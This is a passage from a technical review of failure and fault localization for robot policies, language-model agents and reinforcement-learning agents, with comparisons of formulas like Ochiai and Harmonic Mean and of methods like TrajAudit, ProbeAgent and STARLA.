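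The study used four versions of the search program, each with a budget of 200 or 400 runs, and repeated every combination ten times for every model, for a total of 96,000 runs. For each combination, the researchers built a map from nine of the ten searches, tested it on the runs of the tenth, and rotated until every search had served as the test. They did this with 34 formulas and compared the best ones with eight other measures of how a run is going.

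Their main measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one.

| Method | EO1 | GR00T | Pi0 | SpatialVLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Trajectory | 0.667 | 0.713 | 0.803 | 0.841 | 0.756 |
| Voxel map, Harmonic Mean | 0.665 | 0.673 | 0.746 | 0.732 | 0.704 |
| Acceleration instability | 0.700 | 0.560 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 0.655 |
| Voxel map, Tarantula | 0.659 | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.644 | 0.655 |
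| Voxel map, Ochiai | 0.504 | 0.472 | 0.414 | 0.495 | 0.471 |

The best formula, Harmonic Mean, ranks the failed run first in about 70 of 100 such pairs. This is clearly better than guessing, but it would be a poor basis for predicting whether any single run will fail. Picking the best of 34 formulas after seeing the results could make the method look more accurate than it is, but Harmonic Mean came first for all four models, so luck probably explains little of its lead.

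Acceleration instability, which measures how unevenly the gripper speeds up and slows down, was the best of the seven measures based only on actions or motion, and it beat the map for EO1. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that in EO1's failed and successful runs, the arm may visit similar places but move through them differently, which a list of visited voxels can't show. Optimal Trajectory did best on average, but it needs the positions of the object and the goal. A simulator provides these exactly, but a real robot may have to estimate them.

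A second formula, Rogot2, matched Harmonic Mean in every column. Algebraically, Rogot2 equals Harmonic Mean divided by four, plus one half, so the two rank voxels identically wherever both are defined, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. Six other formulas, including Jaccard, also had the same results as each other, so the study compares fewer than 34 distinct methods.

### Why Ochiai does worse than guessing

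Ochiai did best in the software experiments of Abreu and colleagues, but here it averages 0.471. The formulas may explain why, as an invented example with 600 failed and 400 successful runs shows. The arm always starts in the same position, so every run visits the start voxel. The other three voxels are a mixed one that both failed and successful runs visit, one that only failed runs visit, and one that a single failed run visits.

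| Voxel | Failed runs | Successful runs | Ochiai | Tarantula | Harmonic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 400 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Mixed | 300 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Failures only | 60 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Single visit | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Ochiai gives the start voxel a score of 600 / √(600 × 1,000) = 0.77, even though passing through it doesn't help predict whether a run will fail. The failures-only voxel strongly predicts failure but scores only 60 / √(600 × 60) = 0.32. A run takes the score of its highest-scoring voxel, so the start voxel alone puts every run near the top of the scale. Passing through the failures-only voxel as well doesn't raise the run's score. Nearly all runs therefore get nearly the same score, and the ROC-AUC should be close to 0.5.

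This problem gets worse as the failure rate rises. For a voxel that every run visits, the Ochiai score equals the square root of the overall failure rate. For a voxel that only failed runs visit, it equals the square root of the share of failures that pass through it. If 60% of runs fail, a voxel visited only by failed runs outranks the start voxel only when more than 60% of all failures, or over 360 runs, pass through it.

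Failures are much rarer in ordinary software testing. Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, studied 310 real bugs in Python programs, with medians of 20 tests and one failing test per bug. With 20 tests and one failure, Ochiai gives a score of 1 / √20 = 0.22 to a line that every test runs and 1.00 to a line that only the failing test runs. A harmless line at the top of the ranking also matters less, because programmers read down the list and can dismiss it in a moment. In VoxelSBFL, a harmless voxel at the top can determine the score of every run.

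This explanation is a deduction from the formulas, and Kanwal and colleagues did not test it. It fits EO1, GR00T and SpatialVLA, whose Ochiai results lie between 0.47 and 0.50. It doesn't fully explain Pi0's 0.414, which means that successful runs usually got higher suspicion scores than failed ones. That could happen if Pi0's failed runs stray from the busiest routes, where Ochiai gives its highest scores. A simple check would be to remove the voxels that almost every run visits and recompute the scores.

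Harmonic Mean avoids the problem because it also uses the number of successful runs that stay out of a voxel, which Ochiai ignores. Textbooks write it as one long fraction, but it simplifies to a sum of two differences:

Harmonic Mean = (ef / F − ep / P) + (ef / V − nf / U)

Here V is the number of runs that visit the voxel and U the number that don't. The first difference compares how common the voxel is among failed and successful runs. The second compares the failure rate of the runs that visit it with that of the runs that don't. A voxel that is equally common in both groups scores zero. (For the start voxel, U is zero, so the second difference is undefined and the table counts it as zero.)

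Tarantula gives the start voxel 0.50, but it can give a voxel 1.00 on the evidence of a single failed run, which is a bigger problem here than in a ranked list. When 60% of runs fail, a voxel that only one training run visited has a 60% chance of scoring 1.00. If a new run passes through five such voxels and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one of them is 1.00 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, whether the run succeeds or fails.

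### The effect of voxel size

In the experiments on voxel size, Tarantula improved when the voxels were larger and each one had more visits, as it should if rarely visited voxels are its problem.

| Voxel width | Voxels in the map | Tarantula | Harmonic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31,000–38,000 | 0.525 | 0.695 |
| 0.02 | 5,700–7,500 | 0.655 | 0.704 |
| 0.05 | 570–740 | 0.729 | 0.693 |

At the smallest voxel size, at most about six training runs visit the average voxel, since each run has only 80 recorded positions. Tarantula is barely better than guessing at that size. At the largest size it averages 0.729, which is higher than the main result of 0.704. Harmonic Mean hardly changes with voxel size, and the differences between its three results are not statistically significant.

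So the ranking of the formulas depends on the voxel size. Harmonic Mean has the highest average at both of the smaller sizes, but it comes first for all four models only at 0.02. Kanwal and colleagues chose that size for their main comparison because it balances prediction, detail and computation. A voxel 0.05 wide has almost 16 times the volume of one 0.02 wide, so the larger size gives better predictions but a much less precise location. An engineer might accept that for an alarm but not for finding out where to look.

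### More runs, more coverage

Kanwal and colleagues use the same grid to define a coverage criterion called *workspace voxel coverage*. The tester chooses a set of reference voxels that represent the space where the robot operates. The coverage of a set of test runs is the share of these voxels that at least one run visits. A tester could require a level such as 80% before calling the tests adequate.

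The coverage figure means little unless the reader knows the voxel grid and the reference set. When the researchers compared test runs of Pi0 with the existing map, 84% of the voxels the runs visited were already in the map at a voxel width of 0.01, and 99.7% were at a width of 0.05. Coverage can also rise without the testing being more useful, because an arm that misses the object and wanders may visit many voxels that no sensible run would enter.

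Kanwal and colleagues tested whether higher coverage makes the map better at predicting failures by building maps from 10 to 200 runs, half failed and half successful. With 10 runs, the maps contained between 5% and 9% of the voxels that a separate set of runs visited, and with 200 runs, between 56% and 69%. Over the same range, Harmonic Mean's average ROC-AUC rose from 0.550 to 0.653. Each increase in the number of runs improved prediction in all 16 combinations of model and search program. The researchers didn't test whether runs with higher coverage reveal more failures.

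However, when the researchers compared only maps built from the same number of runs, higher coverage brought no significant improvement for any of the 34 formulas. This resembles what Inozemtseva and Holmes found for software tests. The likely reason is that extra runs also improve the counts in voxels already on the map, which coverage doesn't measure. Ten visits to a voxel give a much better estimate of its failure rate than one, but both add the same amount to coverage.

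### Trying the map on another task

Kanwal and colleagues also applied the maps from the pick-up task, unchanged, to a task called Move-Near, in which the robot moves one object close to another. They ran each model 504 times, then selected between 223 and 342 of those runs to match the failure rates in the first task.

Harmonic Mean's average score fell from 0.704 to 0.572, and its score for SpatialVLA fell from 0.732 to 0.511, which is close to guessing. Zoltar, which ranked only tenth in the first task, now scored highest of the 34 formulas, at 0.589. Acceleration instability scored 0.617 without any training runs, and Optimal Trajectory scored 0.871.

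Each map therefore shows where one model fails at one task. An engineer who changes the task has to collect and label new runs, probably hundreds of them, before the map is useful again. The maps also differ between models. In the pick-up task, the most suspicious voxels lay mainly on the left side of the workspace for EO1, while GR00T had a prominent group on the right. All four models used the same robot, so the maps probably don't just show places where the arm can't physically do the task.

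### Predicting a failure without locating the fault

The study's main limitation is that nobody knows which voxels, if any, are the fault's true location. Researchers who test fault localization on software know where the fault is. Smytzek and Zeller, for instance, used bugs that came with the developers' fixes, so they could check how high each formula ranked the changed lines. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that no such check is possible with their data. The map's ROC-AUC of 0.704 measures how well it predicts which runs fail, but a map can predict failures without locating their cause.

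Smytzek and Zeller's results show that what correlates with failure may not be where the fault is. They had earlier found that details of a program's execution, such as the values of variables, correlate with failure more strongly than the lines that were run. They used these details to adjust the scores that five standard formulas give to lines of code. The chance that a faulty line ranked first rose only from 15.3% to 16.1%, and random adjustments did slightly better, at 17.3%. Many details separated the failing test from the passing ones equally well, but most of them were not where the developers had made the fix.

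Kanwal and colleagues mention that a suspicious voxel could be where the gripper closes too early, where it drifts after missing the object, or where it tries to recover. Their data contain exactly 80 positions per run, so the recordings apparently continue to the end even if the decisive mistake comes early. The map counts every voxel the arm visits after the mistake and discards the order of the visits, so it can't separate the mistake from its aftermath.

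The map may also indirectly reflect the starting conditions. The arm reaches towards the object, so its path largely shows where the object was. If a model fails whenever the object is in the far left corner, the voxels above that corner will look suspicious even if the mistake happens elsewhere, such as in how the model reads the camera image before the arm moves. None of the eight rival measures predicts failure from the object's starting position alone. Such a predictor would have been easy to add, because some versions of the search program already trained one to choose new positions. If it matched 0.704, the path would add nothing to what the tester knew before the run.

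Kanwal and colleagues suggest two uses for the maps. First, engineers could examine failed runs around suspicious voxels, vary the object's position to see whether the same mistake recurs, and train the model on successful demonstrations there. This seems reasonable even with an imperfect map, because the engineers check each suspicion before acting on it. The second use is a safety system that stops the arm when it enters a suspicious voxel. This is harder to support with these results, because the study scored only complete runs and so doesn't show whether a warning would come before the failure or how many successful runs the system would interrupt.

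### Mapping physical conditions instead

A tester can avoid some of this ambiguity by mapping the conditions set before a run. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. The map has eight dimensions, including the object's mass, friction and size, and the number of obstacles. Kim first spread 10,000 runs evenly over these conditions, then concentrated another 10,000 on ranges where the arm had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Runs there give the most information about where success turns into failure.

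From the results, Kim derived an equation for the friction µ at which an object of mass m, in kilograms, has a 50% chance of success:

µ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

For an object of 0.1 kilograms, this gives 0.43. For one kilogram it gives 0.82, but Kim reports 0.62 in the text, so anyone using the boundary should recalculate it from the data. A model that uses all eight conditions predicts failures with an ROC-AUC of 0.780. This isn't comparable with VoxelSBFL's 0.704 because the robots, tasks and ranges of difficulty differ.

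An operator can easily act on an equation of this kind, by weighing the objects or putting rubber on the gripper, but it is less obvious what to do about a cube of space flagged as suspicious. The equation doesn't show what the arm does wrong with a heavy, slippery object, or whether any controller could have held it.

The equation also describes a hand-written control program rather than a learned policy. Kim tested seven VLAs on a separate set of 68 scenes, and all of them failed every time. The hand-written program succeeded in all 68, so the scenes were solvable. One of the VLAs, a version of GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of runs in the simulator Kim had trained it for. Neither kind of map would help explain its failures in the new simulator, because both work by contrasting failed runs with successful ones, and it had no successful runs there.

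## Finding the step where a language-model agent's run goes wrong

A robot arm passes through the same places repeatedly, so Kanwal and colleagues could count how often each place appeared in failed runs. This counting doesn't work well for a language model that uses tools. At each step, the model reads its task and everything that has happened so far, then writes some reasoning and an action, such as editing a file or searching a website. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The state is the whole text, so one differently worded sentence makes it a new state, and two runs rarely share a state after the first few steps.

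The texts are also long. For *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected 102 failed runs of coding agents. The runs average 52 steps of about 5,600 characters each, so the average run is as long as a short novel. Researchers therefore either rank the agent's actions, which do recur, or have a second language model read the run and name the step where it went wrong.

### What makes a step decisive

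Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, give the decisive step a formal definition. For a failed run with steps 0 to T − 1, let R(t) be the replay that puts the ideal action at step t and lets the same agents carry on from there. Then:

K = {t : R(t) succeeds}

decisive step = the smallest t in K

When several agents work as a team, the one that acted at the decisive step is responsible for the failure.

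Some failures have no decisive step under this definition. K is empty if the agent would make another fatal mistake after any single correction. The decisive step can also differ from the one a human reader would choose. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a team of agents has to estimate the earnings from collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. One agent tries several times to find a price and fails. Another then uses an assumed price, and the final answer is wrong. Xia and colleagues call the use of the assumed price the decisive step. But if the first agent had found the price on its first attempt, the run would probably have succeeded, so that attempt would be the decisive step under the definition.

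Wang and colleagues use a looser version, counting a step as decisive if any alternative at that point would have led to success. Taken literally, this makes the first step decisive in almost every run, because a coding agent could in principle write the complete fix straight away. Their annotators avoided this by marking a step only if the agent had settled on a flawed direction there, which required them to judge what counts as a mistake.

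To test some of these judgements, the annotators also rewrote the marked step in 30 randomly chosen runs, without looking at the known solution, and had the agent continue from there. It completed the task all 30 times. This is good evidence that the marked steps belong to K, but not that they are the earliest steps in it. Correcting a neighbouring step might have worked just as well.

### The step that makes failure certain

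Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, look for a run's point of no return. They train small web-browsing agents by having a larger model rewrite failed runs from the first mistake onwards, so they need to know that such a point exists. They prove that every failed run has exactly one *first fatal step*, provided that four conditions hold:

- The agent has a fixed budget of steps.
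- The same actions always lead to the same result.
- The run gets a single pass or fail, at the end.
- The task was solvable within the budget from the start.

A run is recoverable after a given step if some sequence of actions within the remaining budget would still complete the task. If a run is recoverable after step 8, it was also recoverable after step 7, because the agent's eighth action followed by the winning sequence would complete the task from there. A run that stops being recoverable therefore never becomes recoverable again. A failed run is recoverable at the start and not at the end, so it changes exactly once. The step where it changes is the first fatal step, and a different action there would have kept the run recoverable.

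Without a limit on the run's length, an agent could keep acting forever without failure ever becoming certain. On the live web, a page refresh can by chance restore an option the agent had lost, so the same actions don't always lead to the same result. If the task was impossible from the start, no step caused the failure.

The step budget guarantees that a first fatal step exists, but finding that step may not help explain the failure. Suppose a task takes five clicks, the agent has 12 steps, and it reloads the home page 12 times. After the seventh reload it has five steps left and can still succeed. After the eighth it can't, so the eighth reload is the first fatal step, but it is the same action as the other eleven, and an engineer would rather know why the agent started reloading.

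The decisive step can't come after the first fatal step, because if correcting an action makes the run succeed, the task was still solvable just before that action. In the earlier CartPole example, the wrong push came at step 112, and the fall became certain around step 118. A run can also have a first fatal step but no decisive step, because a state is recoverable if any agent could still succeed from it, but a step is decisive only if this agent would have succeeded after the correction.

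Ishmam and Marino's larger model rarely found the first fatal step. Two annotators marked that step in 200 failed runs, and the model chose a step that was too early in 93% of them and the right one in the other 7%. When the annotators instead marked the point where the agent entered a loop it never left, the model was right in about a quarter of the runs and too early in about two-thirds. Choosing too early a step does little harm in this kind of training because it only leads to some unnecessary rewriting. In the 15 failed runs used for training, the larger model took over at the step it had chosen and completed 14 of the tasks, so those 14 runs were still recoverable at that point.

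### Ranking actions instead of states

*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies SBFL to actions in order to improve *skills*, which are packages of written instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. The agent loads a document as a whole, and nothing records which sentences it followed. The method therefore uses actions, which the record of a run contains, in place of lines of code.

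SkillMorph runs each task three times. A language model and a clustering program reduce each run to a list of standardised actions, so that opening a database connection counts as the same action however the agent worded it. For each action, the tool counts the runs with evidence against it and the runs with evidence for it, adds up these counts across tasks, and puts the totals into the Ochiai formula.

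Agents often repair their own errors, which makes plain counting misleading. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stores a document through one connection to a temporary database and searches for it through a second connection, which can't see the document. Suppose the agent does this in nine of ten runs. In four of them it never fixes the problem, and the run fails. In the other five it sees an error message, fixes the problem and passes. Plain counting treats those five runs as evidence that the second connection is harmless.

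SkillMorph treats them as evidence against it. A language model looks at a few steps on either side of each action in a successful run and decides whether the action introduced an error. This question is much narrower than asking which of 50 steps caused a failure. The table shows the effect on the ten invented runs, with two harmless actions added.

| Action | Failed runs | Passed after a repair | Passed without error | Ochiai, plain counts | Ochiai, SkillMorph's counts |
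|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open second connection | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Search the manual | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Run the tests | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

With plain counts, searching the manual gets the highest suspicion score, and the real error scores barely higher than running the tests. With SkillMorph's counts, nine runs contain evidence against some action. The second connection appears in all nine, so it scores 9 / √(9 × 9) = 1.00.

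The drawback is that the score no longer measures association with failure. Suppose the agent mistypes a command in all ten runs and always corrects it, while a different action appears only in the four failed runs and causes all four failures. The typing error scores 10 / √(10 × 10) = 1.00, and the action that causes the failures scores 4 / √(10 × 4) = 0.63. This ranking may suit someone who is improving instructions, because repairs waste time, but someone trying to explain the failures would start with the typing error, which caused none of them.

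SkillMorph also counts every action in a failed run as evidence of failure, even those after the mistake. This again makes it hard to separate a cause from its aftermath, a severe problem in language-model agents. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a software agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one.

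SkillMorph repeats the process over several rounds, revising the skills each time. If an action's failure count has changed since the last round, the tool multiplies the new count by 2(now + 1) / (now + before + 2). A fall from three failing runs to one gives a weight of 0.67, and a rise from one to three gives 1.33, so problems that are already improving rank lower.

With the revised skills, agents solved 88.4% of 490 software tasks in all three attempts, compared with 68.0% with the original skills and 84.9% with the best rival method. The revisions used neither these tasks nor their results. This is good evidence for SkillMorph as a whole but little evidence for its ranking, because Ge and colleagues didn't test the tool without its rule for repaired errors or check whether the top-ranked actions were the real mistakes.

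The same researchers had already applied SBFL to teams of agents in 2025, with a method called FAMAS. As Wang and colleagues describe it, FAMAS re-runs a failed task several times, groups equivalent actions and ranks the groups by a suspiciousness score based on how often they occur. In their test on their 102 coding runs, it found the exact step in 30.4%. They gave it at least three runs per task, but the agent had never succeeded at some tasks, leaving only failed runs to compare. They also note that FAMAS ignores the agent's written reasoning, where many coding failures begin, and that each re-run costs nearly a dollar.

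### How often language models find the right step

The main alternative to counting is to use a language model as a *judge*, which reads the run and names the faulty step. Researchers test judges on four collections of failed runs. In three of them, people marked the step by hand:

- **Who&When** (2025) has 126 short runs and 58 long ones, mostly from teams of agents doing general tasks.
- **RootSE** is Wang and colleagues' set of 102 coding runs.
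- **Traverse**, by Rahman and colleagues, includes 885 failed runs from software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis.

The fourth, **AgentErrata**, comes from Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*. They made successful runs fail by planting an error in each, which gave them 303 failed runs with a known faulty step.

| Runs | Average steps | Method | Exact step | Within three steps |
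|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 9 | Single judge | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Who&When, short | 9 | AgentScope | 25.4% | 65.9% |
| Who&When, long | 50 | AgentScope | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| AgentErrata | – | AgentScope | 31.4% | 54.1% |
| RootSE | 52 | FAMAS | 30.4% | 52.0% |
| RootSE | 52 | TrajAudit | 52.0% | 65.7% |
| Traverse, software | 28 | Six judges | 7.2–26.8% | 17.3–48.7% |
| Traverse, computer use | 33 | Six judges | 22.7–32.3% | 39.9–54.2% |
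| Traverse, biology | 10 | Six judges | 36.8–63.2% | 76.3–84.2% |

The last column makes methods tested on short runs look better than they are. "Within three steps" covers seven steps, so if mistakes were spread evenly over a nine-step run, always naming the middle step would score 78%. The single judge's 78.6% on the short Who&When runs is about the same. In a 52-step run, always naming the middle step would score about 13%, so TrajAudit's 65.7% is far better than this baseline.

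TrajAudit begins with the message from the failed test, which suggests where in the run to look. It also hides the tool output at about 95% of steps, keeping only code changes and output with words such as "error". The judge can open any hidden output. Without the failed test's message, exact accuracy falls from 52.0% to 34.3%.

TrajAudit's accuracy depends heavily on where the mistake is. Depending on which language model was the judge, it found 54–57% of mistakes in the middle of a run but only 19–26% of those in the first fifth. A mistake in the middle is visible as a change from the correct work before it, whereas an agent that misunderstands the task at the start may work consistently towards the wrong goal. When TrajAudit was wrong, it chose a step that was too late 81% of the time, often the one where the flawed plan first appeared in the code.

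This is the opposite of Ishmam and Marino's result, where the model nearly always chose a step that was too early. The difference is probably due largely to what the annotators marked. Wang and colleagues' annotators marked the step where the trouble began, while Ishmam and Marino's marked the step after which the run could not recover. A step between the two would be too late by Wang and colleagues' standard and too early by Ishmam and Marino's.

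Bi and colleagues' method, AgentScope, has the same problem. It checks a run for ten kinds of failure, such as repeating steps or stopping too soon, and then chooses the error that best explains the bad outcome. The step labeled in Who&When is usually the first mistake, but Bi and colleagues found that AgentScope often chose a later step in the same chain of events. This helps explain why it did worse than the single judge on the short runs when any answer within three steps of the label counted as correct.

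AgentScope did far better on AgentErrata than the single judge, which came within three steps of the error only 18.8% of the time. But the researchers planted errors of the same ten kinds that AgentScope checks for, an advantage it wouldn't have with unfamiliar errors. Techniques that outperform others on planted faults also may not do so on real ones, as Pearson and colleagues found for ordinary software.

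The Traverse results come closest to showing what a general-purpose model can do without a specialised method. The six judges included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their makers have since released stronger models, so current judges may do better. Some errors occurred because the judge didn't notice that the run had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score on software runs, 7.2%, partly because it recognised only 31.7% of the failed runs as failures and so could not have located the mistake in the rest.

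A judge's training may matter more than its size. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on runs with every step labelled correct or incorrect, and they report that it located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger judges. On a set of computer-use tasks, using Scout to select the best of several attempts at each task gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 84.3% using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

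A judge with a perfect score on Traverse might still be unable to find decisive steps, because the annotators marked the first mistake, and agents can recover from many first mistakes. Software agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs where they had made a mistake, often because a failing test alerted them, while computer-use agents did so in only 19%. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, because the failure built up gradually. Those runs still have a first fatal step under Ishmam and Marino's conditions, but it may be no more informative than the eighth reload.

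### From one bad step to a failure region

Even a correct diagnosis of one run doesn't show whether the agent would make the same mistake on other tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by building new tasks around the suspected cause.

Suppose an agent adds up some figures correctly but stops without saving the required report. A language model reads the failed run and records what the agent did wrong, when, what it should have done instead, and which feature of the task triggered the error. Here the trigger is having to save a file after finishing a calculation. ProbeAgent then builds *sibling tasks* that keep the trigger and change the rest. For example, a sibling task might require the agent to query a database and save the answer in a different format.

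A badly built task could make any agent fail, so each sibling task must pass several checks. A reference solution must succeed, doing nothing must fail, and a separate model looks for loopholes and missing instructions. The original agent then attempts each sibling, normally three times, and a judge decides whether the same error recurs. Failing for another reason, such as a wrong calculation, doesn't count.

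When there are at least three siblings, ProbeAgent attributes the error to the agent if it recurs in at least two-thirds of them. If the error never recurs, ProbeAgent treats it as specific to the original task. If it recurs in some siblings but fewer than two-thirds, ProbeAgent counts that as weak evidence.

This turns a single bad step into a candidate failure region. The tasks in the region share a trigger but can look quite different on the surface, whereas the cubes in Kanwal and colleagues' map are neighbours in physical space. An engineer can use these tasks to check a repair. Checking it on only the original task would be unreliable, because the agent might pass by luck.

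ProbeAgent also groups failures with similar causes and writes a description of each group. Across 22 combinations of language model and control software, it collected 1,244 failures and produced 536 descriptions. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. There are only about 2.3 failures per description, so most of the groups must be small.

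The recurrence rule is also fairly lenient, because a sibling counts if the error recurs in just one of three attempts. An error that occurs at random in 30% of runs will appear at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The chance that this happens in at least two of three siblings is 73%. ProbeAgent would therefore usually attribute the error to the agent, which is reasonable for an error that common, but this wouldn't show that the trigger contributed to it. An agent that often fails to save files may do so whether or not a calculation comes first. To check whether the trigger matters, a tester would need matching tasks without it, where the error should be much rarer if the diagnosis is right.

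## Searching for faulty episodes and the states they share

ProbeAgent can only start once somebody has seen the agent fail, but two search methods from 2022 produce failures themselves. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) describes STARLA, a program that cuts up recorded episodes and joins the pieces into new ones that are likely to fail. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues (2022) first solve the task with a simple search program, then start the agent at the points where that program only just avoided failing.

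### Grouping states by the agent's own predictions

STARLA tests Q-learning agents. For each action, the network of such an agent outputs a *Q-value*, a prediction of the reward the agent will still collect if it takes that action. The agent takes the action with the highest value. STARLA puts two states into the same *abstract state* if their Q-values are about the same for every action. With buckets of width d, the states s₁ and s₂ belong together if

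⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every action a

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a width of 1, a CartPole state with a value of 41.2 for pushing left and 43.7 for pushing right becomes (42, 44). A state with 41.9 and 43.1 also becomes (42, 44), but one with 42.1 and 43.7 becomes (43, 44).

The bucket width matters a lot. Zolfagharian and colleagues collected 2,111 CartPole episodes with about 250,000 different states, then trained a classifier to use the abstract states in an episode to predict whether it failed.

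| Bucket width | Abstract states | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| 10 | 48 | 79% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% |

With the narrowest buckets, most states are in a group of their own, so a new episode has little in common with earlier ones. The classifier then does no better than always predicting "pass", which is right for about 65% of the episodes. Very wide buckets merge safe states with dangerous ones. The researchers chose a width of 1 for CartPole.

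The STARLA paper describes the method as needing only the agent's training data, but the Q-values it uses come from the network itself. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which compares several testing methods, leaves STARLA out for this reason and because STARLA works only on Q-learning agents.

### Breeding episodes

A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of candidates, recombines the most promising ones and drops the weakest. In STARLA, each candidate is an episode, stored as a list of states and actions. The first population consists of ordinary runs from random starting states, and the CartPole experiment used 1,500 of them. There, an episode counts as a failure if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Dropping the pole doesn't count, because Zolfagharian and colleagues treat only leaving the track as a safety violation.

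The search tries to reduce three numbers, its *fitness functions*:

- **Reward**: the total reward of the episode.
- **Predicted safety**: one minus the classifier's estimate of the probability that the episode fails.
- **Certainty**: the gap between the probability of the action the agent chose and that of its second choice, averaged over the episode.

Episodes with low reward are often faulty, but a car that speeds may also earn a high reward while nearly hitting other cars. The classifier can flag such an episode. Low certainty marks episodes where a small change to a state could make the agent act differently. The search saves any episode that crosses the threshold for at least one of these three measures. In CartPole, the thresholds were a reward of 70, a failure probability of 95% and a certainty of 0.04.

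When an agent performs well, its reward may not guide the search for failures. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that all successful CartPole runs earn the same reward, including those that nearly failed.

The program creates new episodes in two ways. In *crossover*, it picks a promising episode and a random step in it, finds another episode that visits the same abstract state, and swaps everything that follows that state in the two episodes. Suppose that in one episode the cart drifts steadily to the right and recovers, and in another it starts near the centre and later runs off the track. If both pass through the same abstract state, one of the two new episodes can start with the drift and end with the cart running off the track.

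*Mutation* slightly changes one state in an episode, for example by moving the cart or tilting the pole, then runs the agent in the simulator from that state to produce the rest of the episode. This takes a lot of computation, and each CartPole search did it only about 128 times. Crossover needs no simulation, so STARLA can produce thousands of candidates with little computation.

### Why a spliced episode has to run again

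Crossover joins two runs at states with similar predicted rewards, but the cart may be in a different place in each. For example, it may be about to leave the track at the left end in one state and at the right end in the other. If the episode will end in two steps whatever the agent does, a well-trained network predicts a reward of about 2 for both actions in both states. The two states therefore share an abstract state, and an episode spliced there would move the cart instantly from one end of the track to the other.

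Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that abstract states may not match the physical situation. They found little variation in position, speed and angle within each abstract state in their failure rules, so large mismatches are probably uncommon. But even a small jump at the splice can make the rest of the episode impossible or lead the agent to choose a different action. A spliced episode is therefore only a guess about what the agent would do until somebody runs it.

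The researchers therefore run all the final candidates. They put the simulator in the episode's first state and let the agent act. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, they show it the recorded state in place of the real one. If the agent then chooses the recorded action, the run continues. Otherwise, they discard the episode.

This check removes most of the candidates. The average CartPole search produced 5,313 candidates, of which 2,367 were confirmed as failures. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the agent fails if the car crosses the left edge. There, 466 of 2,809 candidates were confirmed. Without the check, the failure count would have been more than twice as high in CartPole and six times as high in Mountain Car.

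The check is also somewhat lenient, because the agent may act on a false observation during a run that counts as a failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues reply that real sensors are noisy and that the recorded and real states were very similar. In CartPole, 94% of the pairs of recorded and real states had a cosine distance below 0.25. This doesn't show that the states were physically close, because cosine distance compares only the proportions between the numbers in each state, not their size. If one cart is twice as far from the centre as another, moving twice as fast, with twice the lean and twice the turning speed, the cosine distance between their states is zero.

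### More failures than random testing, from a weak agent

The table compares STARLA with random testing for the same number of simulated episodes. In the rows marked "free", the tester already has the starting population, so its episodes don't count towards the budget.

| Environment | Episodes | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
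| CartPole | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car, free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

These are averages over 20 searches, and all four differences are statistically significant. The gains are modest, though, and the comparison counts failed episodes rather than distinct faults. Spliced episodes share long stretches with their parents, so many of the extra failures may be variations of the same failure.

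The CartPole agent was also poor, so the experiments don't show how well STARLA finds rare failures. The agent averaged 124 points out of 200 and failed in about a third of random episodes, often enough for random testing to find failures easily. If it failed in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, 1,500 starting runs would have only a 14% chance of including any failure, and the classifier would have almost nothing to learn from. STARLA partly makes up for this by adding episodes from the agent's training, which usually include failures, but those are failures of earlier, less capable versions of the agent.

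Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that random testing might do better where simulation is fast. On CartPole, their STARLA search took 89 minutes on average. Pouget and colleagues ran 5,000 CartPole episodes in ten minutes. At that speed, a tester could run about 44,500 random episodes in 89 minutes and, with this agent, find roughly 14,700 failures, five times as many as STARLA. The two teams used different computers, so this is only a rough comparison. If each episode takes a minute to simulate, however, 5,441 episodes take about 91 hours, and the time STARLA spends on splicing is small by comparison.

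### Rules that describe when the agent fails

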